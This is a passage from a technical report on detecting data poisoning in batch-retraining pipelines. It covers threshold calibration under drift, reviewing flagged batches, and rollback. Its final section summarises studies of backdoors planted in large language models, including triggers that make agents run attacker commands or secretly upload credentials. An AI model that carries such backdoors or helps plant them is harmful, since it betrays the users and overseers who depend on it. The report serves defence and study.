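| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

With 1% outliers, feedback has little effect because the detector must add ordinary cases to meet its quota, whatever the memory contains. With 50% outliers, the intercept is tiny, but feedback multiplies it by ten.

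### Judging additions against a frozen reference

Balachandran's remedy changes both coefficients. A fixed scoring rule ranks each candidate against 1,500 ordinary cases set aside in advance. The memory plays no part in the decision, so existing mistakes can't make new ones more likely, and the slope becomes zero. The remedy also removes the quota. A candidate is added only if it ranks in roughly the top 0.6% of ordinary scores, so a batch with no candidates that unusual adds nothing.

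The absolute limit is essential because a rule that adds cases very rarely could keep the average share of wrong additions per batch low even if every addition was wrong, and the memory would still fill with mistakes. With both changes, the share of wrong cases never exceeded 11.1% in 4,800 runs, and the average false-alarm rate was 5.6%.

However, the safe memory did not improve detection. A detector that used its whole false-alarm budget on the fixed scoring rule had a detection rate that was higher by a median of 11 percentage points. Attackers can also evade the gate by making their outliers more like ordinary cases. As simulated attackers did this, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while false alarms stayed low.

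These figures don't transfer directly to batch screening, because a trusted set has no quota and collects cases that look normal. The closest equivalent in the study is a memory of ordinary cases, which lost only 0.026 AUC. Balachandran also worked with stored features and never retrained the underlying model, whereas the screening loop retrains it after each accepted batch. Accepted poison still creates feedback in that loop by making similar poison look more normal, but the study doesn't show how strong the effect would be. The case for a frozen reference carries over better than the figures do, because it depends only on keeping accepted data out of the evidence for the next decision.

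### Recalibrating on data that may contain poison

A frozen reference doesn't fix a stale threshold. For that, Balachandran proposes a correction called CDC, which calibrates on the recent stream without trying to remove the outliers. Suppose that at most a share $\pi$ of the stream is contaminated. The defender sets the threshold so that only a share $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of all recent cases lies above it. Even if every one of those cases is clean, they make up at most

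$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{1-\pi}=\alpha$$

of the clean cases. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\pi=5\%$, the defender flags the highest 9.5% of 1,000 cases, which is 95. There are at least 950 clean cases, so at most 10% of them are false alarms.

The defender can set $\pi$ by policy or estimate it from how the new cases rank against the old clean ones. Half of the clean cases should fall in the lower half of the ranking. If fewer do, CDC attributes the shortage to contamination. Honest drift towards higher scores also causes a shortage, which inflates the estimate of $\pi$ and makes the threshold more conservative about false alarms. The guarantee for the estimated version requires this effect to outweigh that of any outliers with ordinary-looking scores, which nobody can verify without labels.

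In 1,695 runs with substantial drift, CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. CDC found a median of 67% of the outliers that a threshold based on correctly labelled current data would have found.

CDC needs a lot of data because it adds a safety margin to account for the limited sample. This is a minor problem for single cases but a serious one for batches, because each batch provides only one score. With a policy limit of 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the published margin at 95% confidence uses up the entire flagging budget, so the method flags nothing until the window contains about 190 batches.

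### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Balachandran also proves that any method that recalibrates without labels must lose some ability to detect poisoning. The proof compares an honest change with an attack that produces exactly the same data.

1. The defender has old clean scores and a stream of new, unlabelled scores. The rule for flagging new cases can use nothing else.
2. A share $\alpha$ of the old clean scores lies above some cutoff.
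3. In the first scenario, there is no attack. Honest data have drifted, so that a share $\pi$ of the new scores follows the pattern of the old scores above the cutoff, and the rest follows the old distribution as a whole.
4. In the second scenario, honest data have not changed. A share $\pi$ of the new cases is poisoned, and the attacker has made their scores follow the pattern of the old clean scores above the cutoff.
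5. The two streams of scores have the same distribution, so any rule flags the same share of cases in both.
6. In the honest scenario, every flag is a false alarm. Keeping the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ means flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of the stream.
7. In the attack, all the poisoned cases and a share $\alpha$ of the clean ones lie above the cutoff. Together they make up $\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)$ of the stream, and their scores don't distinguish them.

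The rule can therefore catch at most this share of the poisoned cases:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

For $\alpha=0.10$ and $\pi=0.05$, the limit is 0.69. In a stream of 1,000 cases, 50 are poisoned and about 95 clean ones also lie above the cutoff. The rule is allowed to flag only 100 of these 145, so it misses about 15 of the poisoned cases on average. Stricter false-alarm targets lower the limit considerably.

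| Allowed false-alarm rate | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The argument also applies to batches if each batch has one score and $\pi$ is the share of poisoned batches. Looking at the full contents of a batch removes the limit only if honest drift and the attack produce different contents. Labels supplied with the batch may not help, because the attacker may have chosen them too.

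The limit describes the worst case, and a crude attack may be much easier to catch. The limit also depends on the defender keeping the same false-alarm rate during honest drift. If the defender leaves the old cutoff in place, the test catches all the poison in the attack scenario, but the false-alarm rate in the honest scenario is 14.5% instead of 10%. That may be acceptable if reviewers have time for the extra cases.

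### Looking for clues in the pattern of change

Official guidance suggests judging the cause of a change by its speed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* in 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance uses the gradual nature of drift to distinguish it from poisoning. CPO Magazine describes the contrast as a slow loss of accuracy versus sharp spikes.

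The speed of a change is a useful first clue to whether it is honest, but an attacker can spread poison over many batches to imitate gradual drift. Honest changes can also be abrupt, for example when a sensor breaks.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies attacks that imitate or obstruct honest drift. Some attackers insert individual corrupted cases, which can make a model adapt more slowly to a real change. Others insert a coherent group of false cases that looks like a new pattern, which can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. Both kinds of attack can also waste the time of the people who label unusual cases.

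Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. It resists poison by reducing the influence of extreme cases and ignoring inputs that look corrupted. They assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks are periodic and affect a small share of the data. A patient attacker or a rare but genuine new pattern can violate that assumption.

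Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five established drift detectors on 12 data streams, each with at least a million cases. In one test they gave 5–25% of the cases wrong labels, and in another they inserted 10–100 false patterns of 250 cases each. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both tests. The size of its lead is unclear because they define their main score as a relative *loss* of performance but treat higher values as better. The tests measured how well a classifier performed with each detector, not how often the detector correctly identified a change as honest or malicious.

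Recent results give little reason to treat drift alarms as evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) applied EDDM, which tracks the spacing between a model's errors, to poisoned data from networks of connected devices. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attackers can also poison drift detectors that select data for retraining, although adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful.

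### Evidence that can separate drift from poisoning

Trustworthy labels are the most direct way to identify the cause. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs, which a detector can find without labels, from a change in the relation between inputs and answers, which it usually needs labels to find. A spam filter's inputs change when it starts receiving more messages about invoices, and the relation changes when invoice messages that used to be legitimate become mostly fraudulent. An attacker can imitate the second change by labeling legitimate invoices as spam, but an independent check of a few dozen messages could expose the false labels.

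Provenance, the record of where data came from, can show whether a change began with a new account, device or supplier. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists verifying data sources as the first of the guidance's ten steps. Data from a verified source may still be poisoned, because an attacker could have compromised a genuine supplier.

Comparing independent sources can help even when each is imperfect. Suppose five suppliers contribute equally to a batch of 2,000 whose average is $0.06\sigma$ too high. A general change would raise each supplier's average by about $0.06\sigma$. If one supplier caused the whole shift, its average would be $0.30\sigma$ too high, or six standard errors for a sample of 400. This would identify the source of the change but not prove an attack, because an honest supplier may have bought new equipment. Colluding suppliers can defeat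 the comparison, as they can any scoring by source.

Waiting before using new data can also provide evidence, because it gives moderators time to correct malicious changes. According to CPO Magazine, moderators usually catch and correct such changes to a data source, but a well-timed attack can get into a snapshot before they do. Waiting helps little where nobody is checking the source, and it delays the model's response to real changes.

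### Choosing an update policy

The main policies respond differently to the causes of threshold drift.

| Policy | When the trusted set grows | When honest data change | Effect of screening on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Misses more poison | More false alarms | None |
| Limit scaled to $N$ | Stays correct | More false alarms until the trusted set catches up | None |
| Rolling window of accepted batches | Adjusts | Follows with a delay | False alarms rise with resets, and missed poison can loosen the limit |
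| Recalibration on reviewed batches | Adjusts | Follows after review | None if the defender includes every cleared batch |

A defender can scale the threshold to $N$ automatically, because the scaling corrects a known mathematical effect and requires no judgement about the new data. It can be combined with any policy for handling drift in honest data.

Industrial quality control involves a similar choice between fixed and updated limits. Zago and Capizzi, in *Cautious learning*, describe it as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fixed estimates need a lot of initial data to detect changes well, while continually updated estimates can absorb small, early shifts and become biased. As a compromise, they update the estimates while the process looks normal and stop when it looks suspicious. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter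 learning*, delay updates instead. They report more consistent run lengths between false alarms and better detection of real changes.

These methods deal with ordinary faults, and an attacker may stay below the level that stops an update. Delaying updates protects the alarm threshold only if later evidence reveals the attack before the data enter the calibration set.

A fixed limit also requires more initial data than many operators have. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 300 observations before setting permanent limits for a chart of individual measurements. Each batch produces one discrepancy score, so by that standard an operator would need 300 clean batches, which would take almost six years to collect at one batch a week.

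A longer rolling window of scores allows a stricter test but takes longer to reflect honest changes. Twenty weekly batches cover less than five months and provide barely enough scores for a 5% false-alarm rate.

For most screening systems, the safest policy is to scale the limit to $N$ automatically and recalibrate for drift only on reviewed batches. The review has to include both the batches the test held and some it accepted, especially those that scored just below the limit. If outside evidence supports an honest explanation for the drift, the defender can build a new frozen reference from reviewed data and calibrate a new limit against it. At first there may be too few reviewed batches from the new period for a strict test, so the defender has to accept more false alarms until more batches have been reviewed.

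## What should happen to a flagged batch?

A flag shows that a batch is unusual, and a reviewer has to find out why. When poisoning is rare, most flagged batches are clean, so reviewers have to release clean batches as well as block poisoned ones.

### The review procedure

1. Move the batch to isolated storage that the training system can't read, and record its source, arrival time, score and alarm threshold.
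2. Keep the trusted model $M_0$ in service and go on screening other batches against it.
3. Find the cases or sources that cause the high score.
4. Check them against independent evidence, such as labels from a trusted expert, a second copy of the data from its original source, or a supplier's record of new equipment.
5. Accept the batch, remove the bad cases and rescore the rest, or discard all of it.
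6. Record the decision and the reason for it, and keep a copy of the batch whatever the outcome.

The evidence in step 4 should not come from a model that has trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on an attack that changes only labels. On a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, changing 3% of the labels planted a backdoor that worked on 99.7% of the targeted test images. To find the changed labels, they compared each image's label with those of the most similar images, as judged by a neural network. In one version of the attack, the check had an AUC of 0.546, hardly better than guessing, when the network had trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 when they used a public network that had never seen them.

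In step 5, a reviewer who deletes suspicious cases only until the score drops below the limit can leave bad cases in the trusted set. Suppose the averaging example has 12,000 trusted cases and a batch of 2,000, 60 of which are $3\sigma$ too high. Under the 1% limit, a batch with about 41 such cases has an even chance of passing, so the reviewer could stop after removing 20 and leave 40. It is safer to work out what the bad cases have in common and remove every case that shares it.

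### Splitting the batch to find the cause

Step 3 can take a lot of computing if the reviewer has to retrain the model for every case, so splitting the batch is often faster. The reviewer divides it in half, adds each half separately to the trusted set, retrains, and keeps dividing whichever half still scores too high. Each piece needs a threshold set for its size. In the averaging example, the 1% limit falls from $0.0089\sigma$ for 2,000 cases to $0.0065\sigma$ for 1,000.

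The expected score of a piece that contains poison depends heavily on how the reviewer divides the batch. The table shows this score, in standard deviations of the clean distribution, for the batch with 60 bad cases. The 1% limit is 2.58 standard deviations.

| Cases in each piece | All 60 bad cases in one piece | Bad cases spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
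| 500 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 11.3 | 1.4 |

Splitting a flagged batch at random spreads the poison roughly evenly, so after two rounds most pieces pass the screen. Splitting by supplier, account or arrival time works much better if the poison came from one source.

Suppose a batch comes from 32 suppliers and one of them is bad. Repeatedly halving the batch finds the bad supplier in five rounds with ten retrainings, whereas scoring every supplier separately takes 32. The advantage shrinks as the number of bad suppliers grows, because the reviewer has to keep splitting several pieces in each round. Three bad suppliers can require up to 24 retrainings, and eight can require up to 46, more than the 32 needed to score each supplier separately.

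Halving can fail completely when the bad cases only have an effect together. In the Chest Clinic experiments, seven cases were enough to add a false link between bronchitis and lung cancer. If a split puts four in one half and three in the other, neither half may have enough to change the graph, in which case both score zero. A random split keeps all seven together only about 1.6% of the time.

The reviewer can then do the reverse, leaving out one piece at a time and checking whether the alarm disappears. If the attack needs all seven cases, leaving out any piece that contains one of them will stop it. But this fails if the attacker sent spare cases, because the remaining poison is still enough. Lin and colleagues' method of training on many random subsets can handle both situations better, but it needs far more retraining.

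Once reviewers have confirmed a few poisoned cases, they can search for similar ones. *SAGE* does this for images with a network trained on a separate dataset, so the suspect data can't influence what counts as similar. In tests on attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Having verified clean images from every class mattered more than having many of them. The method depends on someone correctly identifying the first few poisoned images.

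### The cost of removing honest data

Deleting everything suspicious can stop an attack, but it can also discard a lot of unaltered data. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, the attacker had changed 1,500 labels. A defence called SPECTRE stopped the attack by deleting 20% of every class. That removed 10,000 images, at least 8,500 of which still had their original labels. A check based on the public network deleted only 6%, and the retrained model was more accurate and less vulnerable. On three harder versions of the attack, however, this check left about a quarter of the attack's effect in place.

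A method that ranks suspicious cases well can still leave a backdoor in the retrained model. In one comparison, a rival method had a higher AUC than the check that deleted 6%, but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining on the rival's cleaned data. Dey and Islam therefore judge a cleaning method by the model it produces. Reviewers who don't know the backdoor's trigger can't measure the attack's success directly, but they can retrain on the cleaned batch and repeat the model comparison before accepting the batch.

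### How many batches can the team review?

Suppose 200 clean batches arrive each day and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The test flags ten a day on average. A team that can review six a day falls behind by four, and after 30 days it has 120 batches waiting, or 20 days of work.

To keep up, the team needs a false-alarm rate below $6/200$, or 3%, so the threshold has to be above the 97th percentile of clean scores. In general, if $m$ batches arrive each day, a share $\pi$ of them is poisoned, the test catches a share $d$ of those, and the team can review $c$ batches a day, the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ must satisfy

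$$m\big[(1-\pi)\alpha+\pi d\big]<c.$$

This sets a minimum threshold, even if weighing false alarms against misses would favour a lower one. Some slack is also wise, because flags don't arrive evenly. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the team gets four flags a day on average and more than six on about 11% of days, but it can catch up when fewer arrive.

Raising the threshold this far makes poisoning only slightly harder to detect in the averaging example. A batch needs about 32 bad cases to have an even chance of triggering an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 37 at 2%. If the team could review only one batch a day, the rate would have to be below 0.5%, and the number would rise to about 45. Raising the threshold weakens detection much more when the scores of clean and poisoned batches overlap heavily.

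### Evidence on alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that reviewers work equally well no matter how many false alarms they see. Much of the evidence on how false alarms affect reviewers comes from security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible intrusions into computer networks.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers recruited participants through senior contacts instead of at random, so the study describes the work better than it measures how common the problem is. It also cites an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not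 consider false alarms a major issue.

The interviews suggest one reason for the disagreement. Many "false" alarms are what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects its pattern but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The centre couldn't switch the rule off because it would then miss real attacks.

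One security centre investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Similarly, a flagged batch may be clean but reflect a real change. Reviewers can clear it faster if they know what has changed at the source.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured the effect of false alarms on the people reviewing them. Volunteers at a US university judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from distant cities. Half the alarms were false for 25 of the volunteers, and 86% were false for the other 26. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of alarms passed on that were real) was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group.

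With only seven real alarms among 50, precision would have fallen to roughly 30–40% even if people's error rates had not changed, so the fall does not show that their judgement got worse. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, and the difference in the share of real alarms they caught was not statistically significant. The slowdown matters more for planning. Average time per alarm rose from 15.6 to 21.4 seconds, so a team that could handle ten alarms in a given time would handle only about seven. The sessions lasted around an hour, too short to show how months of false alarms affect a team.

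### Poison that reviewers can't see

Human reviewers find some kinds of poison much more easily than others. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that people did well when an attack changed the labels, since a picture of a dog labelled "cat" looks wrong, but did little better than chance when it kept the labels and slightly altered the images. According to *SAGE*, the study used 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks, and the annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged.

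Telling reviewers what to look for doesn't necessarily help them spot poisoned data. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had learned what typical backdoor triggers look like did no better than guessing when they tried to pick the one poisoned image out of each group of five.

Mistakes in review can make later tests less reliable if the cleared data become a reference for them. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relies on 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. Averages over thousands of cases are much less sensitive to one bad example, so this result applies more to small reference sets than to batch screening in general.

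The best way to address this weakness is to give reviewers more than the suspect image to examine. If they can obtain the original photograph from another source, subtracting one image from the other reveals even a tiny alteration. They can also compare cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Both checks require a clean original, which may not exist if the attacker took the photograph. Without one, reviewers have to rely on the record of the source and the batch's effect on the model.

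### Attacks on the review queue

An attacker can also use up the reviewers' time. *RADAMS* (2021), which proposes a way to manage alerts under such attacks, calls them "informational denial-of-service". In the example with a 2% false-alarm rate, the team can do only two extra reviews a day, so an attacker who sends three strange but harmless batches a day makes the backlog grow. Reviewers who examine those batches find nothing wrong.

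When flagged batches exceed review capacity, accepting the excess unreviewed lets poison in, and discarding it loses honest data. Raising the threshold to shorten the queue makes the next poisoned batch more likely to pass. The operator can limit the problem by giving each source a fixed share of review time, so that a source with many flags delays mainly its own data. Like other per-source limits, this requires some obstacle to opening new accounts.

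The attacker may also want reviewers to exclude an honest source. Someone who can slip bad cases into a supplier's data may cause more harm by getting the supplier banned than by poisoning the model. Reviewers can hold the affected batch without banning its source and ask the supplier to resend the data from its own records. Digital signatures would help show whether someone changed the data after the supplier sent it, but they can't protect against an attacker inside the supplier's systems.

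### When the model never sees unusual cases

Holding back unusual data can distort what a model learns, even without an attacker. For example, in the Chest Clinic network, the second layer of the Bayesian network defence flags almost every patient who has bronchitis without breathlessness. Under the standard probabilities, 81% of patients with bronchitis are breathless. If the operator discarded the flagged patients instead of reviewing them, that figure would rise to 99% among the accepted patients with bronchitis.

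As the trusted set filled up with these patients, the model would learn to treat breathlessness as an almost certain sign of bronchitis. Patients without it would then fit the next model even less well. The same could happen to a small language community whose messages a spam filter rarely receives, or to the first reports of a new disease.

Operators can compare how often the screening test holds data from different groups. If one group's data wait much longer for review, reviewers can examine those batches first. A group too small to affect overall accuracy noticeably also needs its own test cases, or nobody will notice when the model gets worse for it. These measures add to the workload, and attackers may try to make their data look like a prioritized group's, so that group's batches still need the same checks.

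### Undoing an acceptance

Reviewers will discover some poison only after the operator has accepted it. Suppose the operator has already accepted batch 60 when reviewers discover that batch 37 was poisoned. With complete records, the operator can recover as follows.

1. Put the model saved before batch 37 back into service if the current one is unsafe.
2. Rebuild the trusted set as it was before batch 37.
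3. Screen the 23 later batches again, in order, adding those that pass.
4. Review again any batches discarded since batch 37, because the poisoned reference may have made clean data look suspicious.
5. Retrain on the rebuilt trusted set, and recalculate any threshold that used scores from the affected period.

Restoring the old model without the other steps would lose everything the model learned from the 23 later batches. Removing only batch 37 would leave in any later poison that passed screening because batch 37 had moved the reference. After a long-duration attack, the search also has to start well before the batch that raised the alarm.

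The continual-learning defence by Pawlak and colleagues only restores the saved weights and skips the poisoned task. This works when the test detects the poison immediately. If the poison is discovered several tasks later, restoring the weights also erases what the model learned from those tasks, and a system that doesn't store old data can't relearn them unless it gets their data from elsewhere.

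Recovery is easier when separate models are trained on separate periods. Wang and Feizi used 24 monthly models for voting, so poison confined to one month would affect only one of them. The other 23 could stay in service while the operator replaced the affected model.

### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security*, the joint guidance mentioned earlier, covers most of the record keeping that rollback needs (NSA and partners, 2025). It recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes, so that nobody can secretly alter earlier entries. Under the guidance, anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. The operator should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the database if the check fails. The guidance also calls for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

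Its advice is that operators should check data before taking them in, deal with any abnormalities and not store suspicious data. This fits less well with offline review, because reviewers can't examine a flagged batch or correct a false alarm if the operator deletes the batch immediately.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, newer guidance from Australia and seven partner countries, advises organisations to keep outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, scan the data automatically for problems including poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists this section as a March 2026 addition. The guidance also recommends a registry of approved model versions and warns that a comparison is invalid if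 someone has poisoned the reference data. Neither set of guidance explains how to choose an alarm threshold.

The NSA guidance treats abrupt change as a likely sign of an attack, yet its first example of a cause of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every affected value at once. A reviewer who applied the rule strictly would treat that batch as a probable attack, when a call to the supplier could confirm whether the units had changed.

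## Does the method work for large language models?

The method works only partly for large language models. A developer can compare a model before and after training on a batch, and this catches some attacks on fine-tuning data, the examples used for short, later rounds of training. In pretraining, the long first stage on web text, poison can be such a small share of the data that a score based on average change will miss it.

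### Substitutes for retraining

Retraining a large model for every batch takes too much compute. A widely used guideline is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so retraining such a model to test a batch of 10 million tokens takes about 26,000 times as much compute as one training pass over the batch alone.

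The closest substitute is a short fine-tuning run on the batch, starting from the trusted model. Developers often use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how complicated a change it can make. Because a short run trains the model on the batch alone, after all its other training, it can exaggerate effects that other data would dilute. Developers should therefore compare it with a run of the same length on clean data.

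One trial run can also miss poison by chance. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model four times on the same poisoned mixture with different random seeds. The training losses were almost identical, but the planted backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

A small stand-in model needs even less compute, but poison that works on the full-sized model may not work on it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on web text that was 0.1% poison, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When a request contained the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The model with 1.7 billion parameters did so on 51.9% of prompts, and the one with 0.6 billion on 13.1%. *Token-Level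 Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning, where a larger base model needed fewer poisoned examples.

The defender can also estimate the effect of training from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss. If $g_B$ is the gradient on the batch and $g_Q$ the gradient on a set of quiz questions, one small training step of size $\eta$ on the batch changes the quiz loss by about

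$$-\eta\, g_Q\cdot g_B.$$

A positive result means the batch makes the quiz answers worse. The estimate is accurate only for small steps, and it can't reveal damage to anything outside the quiz.

Attackers can use gradients too. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) computed the gradient that would teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, then constructed other text with a similar gradient. The model learned the response even though it never appeared in the training data. The constructed text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not significantly change benchmark scores. They designed the technique to let data owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could also use it. A gradient test would reveal the poisoning only if the quiz included the secret prompt.

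### About 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of poison needed to plant a backdoor changes with model size. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the others, all at the two smallest sizes, used half or double that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

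The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table applies the averaging example to whole documents, assuming that clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones and that each poisoned document scores $3\sigma$ above the average.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Shift in the average, relative to typical chance error |
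|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.28 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.15 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.08 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.06 |

Even for the smallest model, the poison shifts the average by much less than chance does, and the attack becomes harder to detect as the model grows. Smaller batches help only if the poisoned documents arrive together. If all 250 were in one batch of 10,000, they would shift the batch's average by 7.5 times its typical chance error. If the attacker scattered them through the largest corpus, about 98% of batches that size would contain none, and nearly all the others would contain just one.

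The model's average performance is an even weaker clue. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, under smooth conditions, the harm to performance on clean text grows with the square of the poisoned share. If 1% poison raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1%, the square law would give a rise of about 0.00000003% at the share in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their training runs followed a different power law, whose exponent varied with model size and training time. But even if the harm were directly proportional to the share, the rise would be only 0.00016%. Both figures are extrapolations, because Halder and colleagues tested much larger shares.

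A near-constant count also favours slow attacks. An attacker could put 100 poisoned documents in each of three batches. A trial run on any one batch might show no backdoor, but the three together would contain more than enough poison to create one. Souly and colleagues scattered their poison randomly through the training data, so spreading it out does not prevent the attack from working. This is another reason to test the accumulated data against a frozen reference.

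### Does the number hold for other attacks?

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a similar behaviour, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

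Pallakonda and colleagues needed many more poisoned examples to train an agent to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it worked often only with about 1,000 or more. It still failed when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data.

Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was even harder to plant in pretraining. At the 0.1% share, or about 500,000 short documents, it survived three later stages of clean training. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect. They did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that further clean training gradually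 weakened a related one.

The poisoning did not show up on ordinary benchmarks in any of this agent work. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

Comparing weights gave a clearer signal. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean twin of each poisoned model with the same recipe, then measured how far each had moved from the original model. The largest change in any block of weights was 2.20 times as large in the poisoned model as in its twin at 4 billion parameters, and 1.46 times as large at 8 billion. This is promising, but with only one clean twin per poisoned model, we can't tell how much clean runs vary or estimate a false-alarm rate. The poisoned examples also made up about half the training data, far more than most outside suppliers could contribute.

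Finding a backdoor's trigger is harder without the earlier model and the new batch of data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to recover the triggers of about 800 backdoored models without the training data or a trusted reference model. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list.

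### Scoring fine-tuning data before training

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed screening fine-tuning data with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers, and that software can extract it from a plain description of the trait.

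To score a batch, the defender compares each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt $x_i$. If $h$ is the model's average activation over an answer and $v$ is the trait direction, scaled to length 1, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big]\cdot v.$$

A high score means that the batch would pull the model towards the trait. A harmless batch by another writer will also differ from the model's own answers, so zero is not a sensible threshold. Calibrating the threshold on clean batches sets the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate depends on the poison. Suppose that the scores of single clean examples have standard deviation $\sigma$ and poisoned examples score $3\sigma$ higher. In a batch of 10,000, 500 poisoned examples shift the batch score by 15 times its standard error. Fifty shift it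 by only 1.5 standard errors, and a two-sided 1% test would detect them about 14% of the time. Real clean batches also differ in topic and style, which would lower the detection rate further.

The defender also has to know which traits to look for, because a direction for flattery does little to help detect a backdoor that uploads passwords. The directions seem fairly durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pretraining and still steer the model after later training, so a defender might extract them from an early checkpoint and keep them as part of a frozen reference.

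Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset will make a model misbehave. An AI agent reads a sample of the data, and a model then rates how strongly the data push towards a given fault and misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common the fault is and how often the target model already shows it.

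The system had an AUC of 0.801 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to build it. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a test set in which half the cases led to misbehaviour, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to about 61%. These error rates are too high for an automatic alarm, but the system is still useful for deciding what to review first. When asked directly for a forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, which is about chance.

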